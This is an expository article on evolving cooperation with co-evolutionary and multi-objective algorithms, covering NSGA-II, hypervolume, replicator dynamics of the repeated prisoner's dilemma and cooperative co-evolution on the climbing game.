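# Evolving cooperation with co-evolutionary and multi-objective algorithms: results and failures

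## How co-evolution and multi-objective search work

Evolutionary algorithms are search methods modelled on Darwinian selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, lets the better ones reproduce with small changes, and repeats. Researchers have long used these algorithms to find behaviour for several agents at once. The short history in *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines* (2014) begins with Robert Axelrod's competing strategies of 1987 and a cooperative system by Husbands and Mill from 1991. Two extensions matter most for such work. In co-evolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving. In multi-objective search, the algorithm chooses which candidates to keep by how they trade off several scores. Researchers in both fields use the word "cooperation" for two different problems.

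### Social dilemmas and common-payoff tasks

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0).

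In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to the partner's earlier moves. Three simple strategies are common in the literature: ALLC always cooperates, ALLD always defects, and TFT (tit for tat) cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds they earn the following totals.

| First player | Second player | First player's total | Second player's total |
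|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | ALLC | 30 | 30 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0 | 50 |
| ALLD | ALLD | 10 | 10 |
| ALLD | TFT | 14 | 9 |
| TFT | TFT | 30 | 30 |
| TFT | ALLC | 30 | 30 |

ALLD scores 14 and TFT scores 9 because TFT cooperates in the first round while ALLD defects, which gives ALLD 5 points and TFT none. Both then defect for nine rounds, earning 1 point each per round.

A common-payoff task has no such temptation, because all agents receive the same score. Suppose two robots must push a crate. If both push from the left, each scores 8; if both push from the right, each scores 5; if they push from opposite sides, the crate doesn't move and each scores 0. The pair can still get stuck on the right, because a robot that switches sides alone lowers both scores from 5 to 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. *Cooperative Multi-Agent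 Learning*, Panait and Luke's survey of the field, warns that many methods with a separate learner for each agent converge to Nash equilibria even when these are poor for the team.

Results do not carry over between the crate problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The crate robots must change their behaviour together, and once both push from the left, neither gains by switching alone. Two players who have reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma remain exposed, since either would gain 2 points in the next round by defecting. An algorithm that reliably coordinates robots may therefore have no defence against a defector, and a strategy of punishing defectors does not help the crate robots, because neither of them benefits from defecting.

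The way the designer assigns scores can determine which of the two problems the agents face. If each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both payoffs, each gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one cooperates and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does. Scoring can also turn a shared task into something close to a dilemma. Panait and Luke describe two robots that gather items and must cross a narrow bridge to deliver them. If each robot earns credit only for the speed of its own gathering, neither has an incentive to let the other cross first. The word "cooperative" in a paper's title is little guide to which problem the agents face, since Panait and Luke apply it to any set-up in which the experimenter intends to encourage cooperation, even if the agents fail to cooperate.

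### The evolutionary loop

The basic loop is the same for both problems. The algorithm starts with a random population. It evaluates every member and assigns it a fitness, the score used to choose which members reproduce. It then selects parents, combines and mutates them to produce children, and replaces older members with the children. Each pass from evaluation to replacement is called a generation.

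Three letters can encode a simple strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. ALLC is then CCC, ALLD is DDD and TFT is CCD. Mutation occasionally flips a letter, so TFT can turn into ALLC in one step. A common selection rule, the binary tournament, draws two members of the population at random and makes the fitter one a parent. Selection depends on payoff, not on cooperation itself, so TFT spreads if its total payoff is higher than those of the strategies it is drawn against.

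In ordinary optimisation, a candidate's fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population. A 40-kilometre delivery route is the same length whichever other routes are present. In co-evolution, fitness depends on the other candidates, and Panait and Luke call it "context-sensitive and subjective". For example, the ALLD strategy stays the same, but its score changes with its opponents. A single ALLD player among ALLC players earns 50 in each ten-round match, while its neighbours earn 30 from one another, so it reproduces quickly. As its descendants replace the cooperators, more of its matches are against other defectors, and when only ALLD remains, each player earns 10 per match. Among TFT players, the same ALLD player would have earned 14 per match while its neighbours earned 30 from one another.

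This makes progress hard to judge from the scores. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, treats the lack of an explicit measure of quality as the feature that sets co-evolutionary algorithms apart. They select individuals only by the outcomes of interactions. If a chess player begins to beat an opponent it used to draw with, the player may have improved, or the opponent may have got worse. Panait and Luke point out that the player could even have got worse too, if the opponent declined faster. They call this the Red Queen effect.

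Researchers have tried to give co-evolution a stable measure of progress by testing current candidates against old or fixed opponents. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", an archive of the best opponent from each generation that new candidates must also face. It also reviews Nolfi and Floreano's experiments with predator and prey robots, whose populations could cycle between strategies that gave only a temporary advantage. Keeping ancestors as test opponents reduced the cycling, but it also put candidates under growing pressure to beat past generations instead of the present one.

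### One population, or one for each role

In his lectures on evolutionary optimisation, Pošík (2014) distinguishes one-population from N-population co-evolution. In a single population, members interact with each other. As a strategy spreads, it meets its own copies more often, so its success depends increasingly on how it does against itself. This is why ALLD falls from 50 points to 10.

Cooperative co-evolution keeps a separate population for each role in a team. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) gives the example of a football team with separate populations of attackers, midfielders, defenders and goalkeepers. To evaluate a goalkeeper, the algorithm takes one member from each of the other populations, called collaborators, has the complete team play, and credits the goalkeeper with the result. Each such test is called a trial.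 Selection and breeding then happen within each population, so goalkeepers compete for offspring only with other goalkeepers. The name "cooperative co-evolution" refers to this procedure, and the evolved agents may not behave cooperatively. Designers can also breed whole teams instead, which changes the level of selection.

Separate populations make the search smaller. With three roles and 100 members in each population, there are a million possible teams, but testing each member once takes only 300 trials. The risk is that a good goalkeeper tested with a hopeless defence can lose its place. How often this happens depends on the rule for choosing partners. *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines* traces these rules from testing each individual with all members of all other populations, to testing with a subset, to using one partner from each. In 1994, Potter and De Jong used the current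 best member of each other population as the partner.

Luke and colleagues compared the main options on eight mathematical test functions of 100 variables, with a million trials per run and 100 runs for each setting. Partners were the best members of the previous generation, random members, or members shuffled into groups, with each group tested together in one trial. Choosing the best members worked best on the two easiest functions, a sum and a median, but did not stand out elsewhere. Shuffling did best on most of the harder functions. Updating all populations in the same generation (parallel timing) did at least as well as updating them in turn. A second trial per member improved results on several harder problems, but rarely by much.

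Other experiments favour different rules for choosing partners. In *Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025), designs improved steadily over ten runs only when partners were chosen from among the fittest members. Under two of the three alternatives, evolution stalled after 60 or 90 generations, and under the third the designs showed no trend. The two studies differ so much in task and population size that they hardly contradict each other, but together they rule out a single best way of choosing partners. In all of this work the parts share one score, so it provides no evidence about temptation.

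When a member has several trials, the designer must also decide how to combine the scores. Averaging them favours members that do tolerably with many partners over the one that does best with the right partner, a tendency called relative overgeneralisation. Luke and colleagues therefore use the maximum, citing earlier work that found it best overcomes the method's known failures. *Cooperative Coevolution versus Monolithic Evolutionary Search for Semi-Supervised Tabular Classification* (2026) also uses the maximum in its data-classification system. Each candidate works once with the best member of the other population and once with each of several random members, and keeps its highest score.

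### Several objectives at once

So far each candidate has had one score, but many team tasks have several conflicting objectives, such as the number of samples a group of rovers collects and the battery charge left at the end. Multi-objective algorithms compare candidates by Pareto dominance. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition for objectives to be maximised: *x* dominates *y* if *fᵢ(x)* ≥ *fᵢ(y)* for every objective *i*, and *fⱼ(x)* > *fⱼ(y)* for at least one objective *j*. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Six invented rover plans illustrate this.

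| Plan | Samples | Charge left | Plans that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | none |
| B | 8 | 8 | none |
| C | 2 | 20 | none |
| D | 7 | 10 | none |
| E | 6 | 6 | B, D |
| F | 5 | 5 | B, D, E |

Plans A, B, C and D make up the front. Moving from one to another always gives up something on one objective.

An older and simpler approach multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results into one score. Srinivas and Deb (1994) objected that the solution then depends largely on the weights. In the ten-round game, for example, with the two players' totals as the objectives, mutual cooperation (30 and 30) wins under equal weights, but ALLD's exploitation of ALLC (50 and 0) scores higher once the first player's weight passes 0.6.

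A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front whatever the weights. If *w* is the weight on samples and 1 − *w* the weight on charge, plan A scores 2 + 18*w* and plan C scores 20 − 18*w*, so the better of the two always scores at least 11. Plan B always scores 8, and plan D never scores more than 10. Neither compromise can score highest, although no other plan dominates them. Geometrically, a weighted sum moves a straight line in from outside until it touches the first candidate, and the line never reaches candidates in a dent between two others. Santos and colleagues give this failure on non-convex problems, which have such dents, as one reason to work with whole fronts.

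The standard algorithm for doing so is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). It is still widely used. One generation with a population of size *N* runs as follows.

1. The *N* parents produce *N* children by tournament selection, recombination and mutation.
2. The algorithm pools parents and children into one group of 2*N*, so that a good parent can survive alongside its offspring.
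3. It sorts the group into fronts. For each candidate it counts how many others dominate it. Those with a count of zero form the first front; the algorithm sets them aside, lowers the counts of the candidates they dominate, and takes the new zeros as the second front, continuing until it has placed everyone.
4. It fills the next population front by front until a front no longer fits.
5. From that last front it takes the candidates with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how much empty space surrounds them.

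To compute crowding distance, the algorithm sorts a front by each objective in turn, measures the gap between each candidate's two neighbours, and divides it by the range of that objective. It then adds up the results over all objectives. Candidates at either end receive an infinite distance, so the algorithm selects them first. Suppose *N* is 3 and the six plans are the pooled group. The first front has four members for three places. A and C are at the ends and stay. B has a crowding distance of 13/18 + 8/18, about 1.17, and D has 6/18 + 12/18, exactly 1, so the algorithm drops D.

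*Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) notes that the first front usually outgrows the population after the early generations. Crowding distance then decides which solutions survive, in step 5. The original version computes the distances once and does not update them after each removal. Two close neighbours each lower the other's crowding distance, so the algorithm can discard both and leave a gap. The theoretical analysis in *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) treats this as a general flaw, and *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) describes a repaired version that recomputes the distances after each removal.

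Researchers mostly compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, which is the size of the region of objective space that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), the survivors A, B and C cover an area of 112. A, C and D would have covered 116, so a rule that maximised hypervolume would have kept D instead of B. The measure is popular because, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains, a set of candidates that dominates another has a higher hypervolume. Exact computation takes very long when there are many objectives, so researchers then estimate the volume by random sampling.

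When neither set dominates the other, the choice of reference point can decide which ranks higher. Measured from (0, 0), plans A and C together cover 76 and plan B alone covers 64. Measured from (1, 1), they cover 37 and 49, so the order reverses. A reported gain in hypervolume is therefore hard to interpret without the reference point, and even with it, readers can't tell from the gain which trade-offs a front contains.

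Co-evolution can also use dominance directly, by treating each opponent as a separate objective. Casas describes a 2001 poker experiment in which Noble and Watson did this. Over ten rounds against ALLC, ALLD and TFT, in that order, ALLC scores (30, 0, 30), ALLD (50, 10, 14) and TFT (30, 9, 30). ALLD has the highest average, about 24.7 to TFT's 23. Under dominance, TFT eliminates ALLC, but TFT and ALLD rank equally because each scores higher against some opponent. Casas reports that the poker players beat those from an ordinary genetic algorithm, though the results were not remarkable. Every opponent also adds an objective, and Santos and colleagues caution that crowding distance becomes a weaker guide from about four objectives upwards.

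## Mathematical analysis of reciprocity under selection

Evolutionary game theory treats strategies as types that compete for shares of a population. Its basic model of selection is the replicator equation:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of type *i*, *fᵢ* is its average payoff, and *f̄* is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows if its payoff is above the population average and shrinks if it is below. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that the equation is deterministic and implicitly assumes an infinite population. The simplest version also assumes a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

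### The dilemma played once

Let *p* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3 from other cooperators and 0 from defectors, so its average is 3*p*. A defector averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defectors are therefore ahead by 1 + *p* whatever the mix, and the replicator equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = −*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *p*),

which is negative whenever both types are present. The population's average payoff, 1 + 3*p* − *p*², falls from 3 to 1 as the cooperators disappear. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, describe the same outcome for the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma in general. It needs only the usual order of the payoffs, with *T* (temptation, here 5) above *R* (reward, 3), *R* above *P* (punishment for mutual defection, 1) and *P* above *S* (the exploited cooperator's payoff, 0).

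### Two thresholds in the repeated game

Repetition changes the result because TFT can withhold cooperation from defectors. Suppose a share *x* of the population plays TFT and the rest play ALLD. Using the ten-round totals from the table in the previous section, TFT earns 30 against TFT and 9 against ALLD, an average of 9 + 21*x*. ALLD earns 14 against TFT and 10 against ALLD, an average of 10 + 4*x*. TFT earns more when 17*x* exceeds 1, so it spreads if its share is above 1/17, about 6 per cent, and dies out below that. Both pure populations are stable against small numbers of the other type.

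If ALLC is added to a population of TFT, both types earn 30 against each other and against themselves, so their shares don't change under the replicator equation. If a share *y* plays ALLC, a lone ALLD player earns 14 from each TFT player and 50 from each ALLC player, an average of 14 + 36*y*. This exceeds the residents' 30 when *y* is above 4/9. A fully cooperative population can therefore be either safe from defectors or open to them, depending on the ratio of ALLC to TFT, which doesn't affect the residents' own payoffs.

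### How drift joins the steps into a cycle

In a finite population, *y* changes by neutral drift because some players have more offspring than others by luck, whereas in an infinite population it would stay constant. With one ALLC player among 99 TFT players, neither type has an advantage, so the expected number of ALLC players stays at one, and the chance that the number ever reaches 45 (just over 4/9) is 1 in 45. In a larger population, each such mutant is less likely to spread that far and takes longer to do so, but more mutants arise, so the process is slower but doesn't stop.

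The way back from defection needs luck too, since a single TFT player earns less than the defectors around it. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives the chance that one TFT mutant takes over a population of 100 ALLD players as 0.013, in a version of the game with occasional errors. That is small, but greater than the 0.01 that a neutral mutant would have. The reverse takeover is much harder. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Identifying Bridges and Catalysts for Persistent Cooperation Using Network-Based Approach*, give a formula for the ratio of the two chances in a population of *N*:

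exp{*β*[*N*(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)/2 − *a* + *d*]}

Here *β* is the strength of selection, *a* and *b* are the first type's payoffs against itself and the second type, and *c* and *d* are the second type's payoffs against the first type and itself. With the ten-round payoffs expressed per round (3, 0.9, 1.4 and 1) and Chen and Fu's values of *N* = 100 and *β* = 0.1, TFT is about 1,500 times more likely to replace ALLD than ALLD is to replace TFT. Defectors rarely replace TFT directly, but return after ALLC has spread by drift.

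*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) analysed these three strategies in finite populations with mutation, and found that the population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, but the population could still spend almost all of its time at TFT. One example subtracts 0.8 points per match from TFT's payoff because it is more complex than the other two strategies, and gives an exploited cooperator 0.1 instead of 0. ALLC then earns 30 to TFT's 29.2, so selection itself pushes the population from TFT to ALLC. With the same payoffs, TFT needs about 10 per cent of the population to displace ALLD.

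### No strategy is safe from every mutant

The cycle is not unique to TFT. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it outperforms every possible mutant that is rare enough. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, disputed Axelrod's argument that reciprocal strategies have this property. They argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses its moves at random, has it. Two copies of a pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant that acts identically on that sequence, but would respond differently to moves that never occur, earns exactly the same payoff, so selection can't remove it.

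Such a hidden difference matters once a third strategy appears. Tit for two tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row, so among TFT players it behaves exactly like TFT. Suspicious TFT defects first and then copies its partner. Over ten rounds, TFT and suspicious TFT take turns exploiting each other and earn 25 each. Tit for two tats keeps cooperating after the first defection and earns 27 against suspicious TFT, which earns 32. Suspicious TFT therefore gives the more forgiving tit for two tats an advantage over TFT, and it scores higher against tit for two tats than tit for two tats does against itself.

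Many strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant does strictly better. Some of them can still be invaded indirectly, when a neutral mutant drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage, as ALLC does for ALLD. In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, van Veelen (2012) distinguished these strategies from neutrally stable ones that resist such invasions. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma can be invaded indirectly if the game is likely enough to continue.

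This applies to defection as well. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), García and van Veelen show how a population of ALLD can be invaded. Suspicious TFT is neutral there, because it defects first and then has only defections to copy. Suppose it drifts up to a share *z*, and a mutant appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. With the payoffs used here, the mutant earns 8 against ALLD and 27 against suspicious TFT over ten rounds. Its average payoff, 8 + 19*z*, exceeds the residents' 10 when *z* is above 2/19, about 11 per cent.

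Engineers who evolve strategies with genetic algorithms have often treated a collapse of cooperation as a failure of learning. If García and van Veelen are right, better search or cleverer strategies won't prevent it. The theorem doesn't determine how much of the time a population cooperates, though. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) examines that question for the unlimited set of strategies that finite automata (machines with a finite number of internal states) can play. Cooperation and defection alternated indefinitely, and defection was substantially more frequent. This result is much less favorable to cooperation than the one Imhof and colleagues obtained with three strategies. Penalizing complexity also helps defectors. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) proves that even small penalties give ALLD an invasion barrier, a minimum share of the population that any mutant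 must reach before it can spread. The average level of cooperation can still be above zero.

### Mistakes and win-stay, lose-shift

The analysis so far assumes that players always carry out their intended moves, but mistakes harm TFT badly. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, they alternate between exploiting and being exploited, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3, until a second mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a very long game they spend a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. ALLC avoids this retaliation, so it now has a real advantage over TFT and no longer depends on drift.

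Nowak and Sigmund proposed win-stay, lose-shift as a better strategy under these conditions. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, earn 1 each, and return to cooperation in the round after. Win-stay, lose-shift also prevents ALLC from invading, because if it defects by accident against ALLC, it earns 5 and keeps defecting.

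Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against ALLD because it tries cooperation again every second round. Over ten rounds it earns 5 and ALLD earns 30. In a long game it can resist ALLD only if *R* is greater than the average of *T* and *P*. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, *R* equals that average, and ALLD can enter as a neutral mutant. ALLD then gains, because it earns 10 against itself while win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 against it. A slightly higher reward for mutual cooperation would reverse this. Which of the two strategies is better therefore depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

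In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that mistakes can also create stability. A pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of erring and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors eventually produce every sequence, so a mutant that reacts differently to some of them earns a lower payoff and is no longer neutral. ALLD also meets the condition, so errors can stabilize defection as well as cooperation.

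### Extortionate strategies

In 2012 Press and Dyson described a family of strategies with which one player can dictate a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. The extortionate members of the family enforce

*s*₁ − *P* = *χ*(*s*₂ − *P*),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the average payoffs per round of the extortioner and its partner, and *χ* is the extortion factor. With *χ* = 2, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always twice its partner's.

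With the payoffs used here, one strategy that does this cooperates with probability 7/9 after mutual cooperation and 2/3 after exploiting its partner, and otherwise defects. Against ALLC it cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and averages 3.5, while ALLC averages 2.25. Any increase in the partner's payoff raises the extortioner's by twice as much. Against ALLD, TFT or a copy of itself, play ends in mutual defection and both average 1.

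As extortioners spread they meet each other and earn only 1, while a lone ALLC player among them earns 2.25 and can invade. According to García and van Veelen, who cite work by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion is never a stable outcome of evolution but can act as a catalyst for cooperation. With these payoffs, an extortioner is neutral in a population of defectors, so its share can grow by drift. Once that share passes 4/9 (the match with the earlier threshold is a coincidence), an ALLC mutant averages more than 1 and spreads where it would otherwise have died out.

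Chen and Fu measured this effect in a set of 25 strategies by comparing the long-run population with and without each one. The extortioner with *χ* = 2 was the second most important catalyst for fully cooperative strategies. Win-shift, lose-stay ranked first, although it is the reverse of Nowak and Sigmund's win-stay, lose-shift and a poor strategy by most standards. The ranking is specific to these 25 strategies, but it illustrates how a strategy can matter for cooperation without ever becoming common.

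### Game length, assortment and mutation

Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it. In a ten-round game, a player who copies TFT for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against TFT, while TFT earns 30 against itself. Once everyone defects in round ten, the same reasoning applies to round nine, and so on back to the start. Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that mutual defection is dynamically stable when the number of rounds is known, but the population need not end up there. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) adds strategies that try to start cooperation and others that respond to such attempts. For some payoffs, the population then keeps oscillating, and cooperation periodically returns.

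Most models avoid the problem by making the number of rounds uncertain. If another round follows with probability *δ*, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *δ*). Setting *δ* = 0.9 gives the same expected totals for ALLC, ALLD and TFT as the ten-round table. TFT resists a rare ALLD mutant only if *δ* exceeds (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 1/2 here, so the expected length must exceed two rounds. For an expected length of *n* rounds, the two thresholds become 1/(2*n* − 3) and (*n* − 2)/(2*n* − 2).

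| Expected rounds | Share of TFT needed to displace ALLD | Share of ALLC that lets ALLD return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 4/9 |
| 50 | 1/97 | 24/49 |

Longer games make it much easier for TFT to get started, but they do little to keep defectors out afterwards, since the second threshold never reaches one half. Simulations with a broader set of strategies in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* also suggest that cooperation is unlikely to evolve in games shorter than about ten rounds. The outcome also depends on the payoffs. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* restricts players to strategies that tend to match their partners, and finds that long games stabilise cooperation if *R* + *P* is greater than *S* + *T*. Otherwise the population oscillates. The payoffs used here don't meet this condition, since *R* + *P* is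 4 and *S* + *T* is 5.

Assortment, the tendency of like to meet like, affects both thresholds. *Repeated games with partner choice* defines it as *r* = *P*(*i*|*i*) − *P*(*i*|*j*), the probability that a player of type *i* meets its own type minus the probability that a player of another type meets type *i*. Even in the one-shot game, cooperators can invade defectors if *r* is above 1/3 and replace them entirely if it is above 1/2. Repetition lowers the requirement for invasion. A rare TFT player among defectors earns 30 with probability *r* and 9 otherwise, so its average payoff exceeds the defectors' 10 once *r* is above 1/21. With *r* at 0.2, the share of ALLC at which defectors can invade again rises from 44 to 58 per cent. These figures are consistent with the main positive finding of *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, that a small amount of assortment was enough for high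 levels of cooperation, although reciprocity alone produced mostly defection.

Networks produce assortment by letting players interact and reproduce only among neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives a general condition for weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as before, selection favours the first type if

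*σa* + *b* > *c* + *σd*,

where the number *σ* depends on the network and on how players replace each other. A large well-mixed population has *σ* = 1. Cooperation in the one-shot game needs *σ* above 5/2, whereas TFT in the ten-round game beats ALLD with any *σ* above 1/4. Perc and Szolnoki recount how Nowak and May found in 1992 that cooperators on a grid survive by forming clusters, and how networks with a few very well-connected players later proved even more favourable. They also cite evidence that spatial structure doesn't always help, so *σ* has to be worked out case by case.

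Population structure can preserve the cycle instead of ending it. The model in *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations* (2007) consists of many local groups with some mixing between them. In one range of conditions, ALLD takes over every group. In another, most groups remain full of defectors, and defectors migrating from them keep ALLC from displacing TFT in the other groups.

Mutation can also carry TFT over the threshold. Selection against TFT is strongest when TFT's share is around 1/34, half the threshold. If players reproduce in proportion to payoff, selection then reduces that share by about 0.14 percentage points per generation. If mutation adds TFT players faster than this, they cross the threshold without luck. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports such an effect even for players who use very little past information. Diversity undermines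 the stability of defectors, and mixed communities of cooperators are more resilient than uniform ones. The effect matters most when the benefit of cooperation is only one to two times its cost. However, more mutation doesn't necessarily bring steady cooperation. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 2015 model in which mutation sets off lasting oscillations. García and van Veelen argue that how mutation explores strategies affects the level of cooperation more than the players' cognitive sophistication does.

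### Fixed strategy sets and fixed payoffs

Nearly all the exact results above depend on a short list of strategies, and the choice of strategies can bias the result. Two of the usual three open with cooperation, so without selection, random mutation would produce a population in which two thirds do so. García and Traulsen compared this set with the full set of eight strategies based on the partner's last move (the three-letter codes of the previous section), in populations as small as 20. Reciprocity still evolved, but the three-strategy model had overestimated cooperation modestly but noticeably. Under weaker selection, strategies that modellers usually discard, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, could be as common as ALLD.

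The replicator equation also gives every type its exact average payoff. In an evolutionary algorithm that tests each candidate in a single match, the payoff depends on the opponent drawn. In a population of mostly defectors, a TFT player scores 9 against a defector and 30 against another TFT player. With few players and few matches, chance can move a strategy's share across a threshold in either direction, so the thresholds 1/17 and 4/9 predict the direction of selection better than the timing of a change in any one run.

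Finally, the models hold payoffs constant. Stewart and Plotkin dropped this assumption in *Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Games* (2014) and let mutation alter payoffs as well as strategies. When larger benefits came with larger costs, cooperation often collapsed, and the average payoff could fall even as the reward for mutual cooperation rose. The ten-round game shows how this can happen. Suppose that players come to invest more in each other, so that mutual cooperation yields 4 instead of 3, but exploiting a cooperator yields 8 and being exploited yields −2. Cooperators do better among themselves, but TFT now needs a share of 3/26 to displace ALLD, about twice as much as before, and defectors can return once the share of ALLC passes 23/63, or 37 per cent instead of 44.

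## Mathematical analysis of teams that share one payoff

Agents that always receive the same score as one another have nothing to gain by defecting, so the cycle of reciprocity and defection does not arise. Cooperative co-evolution can still settle on a poor team, because each candidate's score depends on the partners it happens to meet. A good action scores poorly while few partners play the matching action, and selection may remove it before the matching action becomes common.

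### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier devised the climbing game in 1998, and researchers have used it ever since to compare learning methods. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff, shown in the table.

| First agent's action | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b | Second agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
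| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best pair is (a, a), which pays 11. At the start of a run, however, partners choose more or less at random. If the second agent plays each action a third of the time, the first agent's averages are

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

Selection on the average therefore favours c and most strongly disfavours a, the only action that can earn 11. The second agent's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also moves towards c. Choosing c would be sensible if partners stayed unpredictable, but they are unpredictable only at the beginning, and a may have disappeared by the time their behaviour settles.

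When both agents play c, they earn 5. The first can raise their shared payoff to 6 by switching to b, and the second can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stop there because an agent that switched to a alone would lower the payoff to −30. Both (a, a) and (b, b) are Nash equilibria, but small improvements from c lead to (b, b), the worse of the two.

### Wiegand's model

Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, asked whether cooperative coevolution can be expected to find the best team. He assumed infinite populations and tested every candidate with every member of the other population, to separate the effects of chance from relative overgeneralisation (the tendency to favour actions that do acceptably with many partners).

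Let *xᵢ* be the share of action *i* in the first population, *yⱼ* the share of action *j* in the second, and *aᵢⱼ* the payoff when they meet. The average scores are

*uᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼyⱼ* and *wⱼ* = Σᵢ *aᵢⱼxᵢ*,

and the shares in the next generation are

*xᵢ*′ = *xᵢuᵢ*/*ū* and *yⱼ*′ = *yⱼwⱼ*/*ū*.

This is a two-population version of the replicator equation with discrete generations. Because the agents share every payoff, both populations have the same average score, *ū*. Reproduction in proportion to score requires positive payoffs, so for the climbing game one can add 31 to every entry. If all three actions start with equal shares, a falls from 33.3 to 29.8 per cent in both populations after one generation, while c rises to 39.5 per cent in the first and 41.9 per cent in the second. In later generations, c nearly takes over both populations, then b replaces it in the first and afterwards in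 the second.

If the populations are finite, b may have died out of the second one by then. The pair would then stay at (b, c), with a payoff of 6, until a mutation brought b back.

Action c changes the outcome even though it doesn't survive. Suppose that both populations contain only a and b, with the same share *p* of a. Action a then scores 41*p* − 30 and b scores 7 − 37*p*, so a spreads if *p* exceeds 37/78, about 47 per cent. From equal halves, the populations would reach the best pair, but adding c leads them to a worse one.

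Wiegand proved that the best team is always stable in this model if its payoff is unique. When nearly everyone plays the pair (*i*, *j*), the share of a rare alternative *k* in the first population is multiplied each generation by *aₖⱼ*/*aᵢⱼ*. The alternative disappears if this ratio is below 1, and the same holds for the second population. A pair is therefore stable if its payoff is the highest in both its row and its column. The highest payoff in the table meets this condition, but up to *n* pairs can meet it in a game with *n* actions for each agent. In the climbing game, (b, b) also meets it. Near that pair, the share of a rare action a falls to 1/38 of its previous value in a single generation.

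Stability doesn't determine which pair the populations reach. Wiegand estimated how often they reach each peak by running the model from 5,000 random starting points on an eight-by-eight payoff table with two peaks, 100 and 75 high. As he narrowed the higher peak in steps from 44 per cent of the table to less than 5, without changing its height, fewer and fewer starts led to it. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that breeds complete solutions converges to the global optimum, so neither small samples nor unlucky mutations can explain the failure to reach the higher peak.

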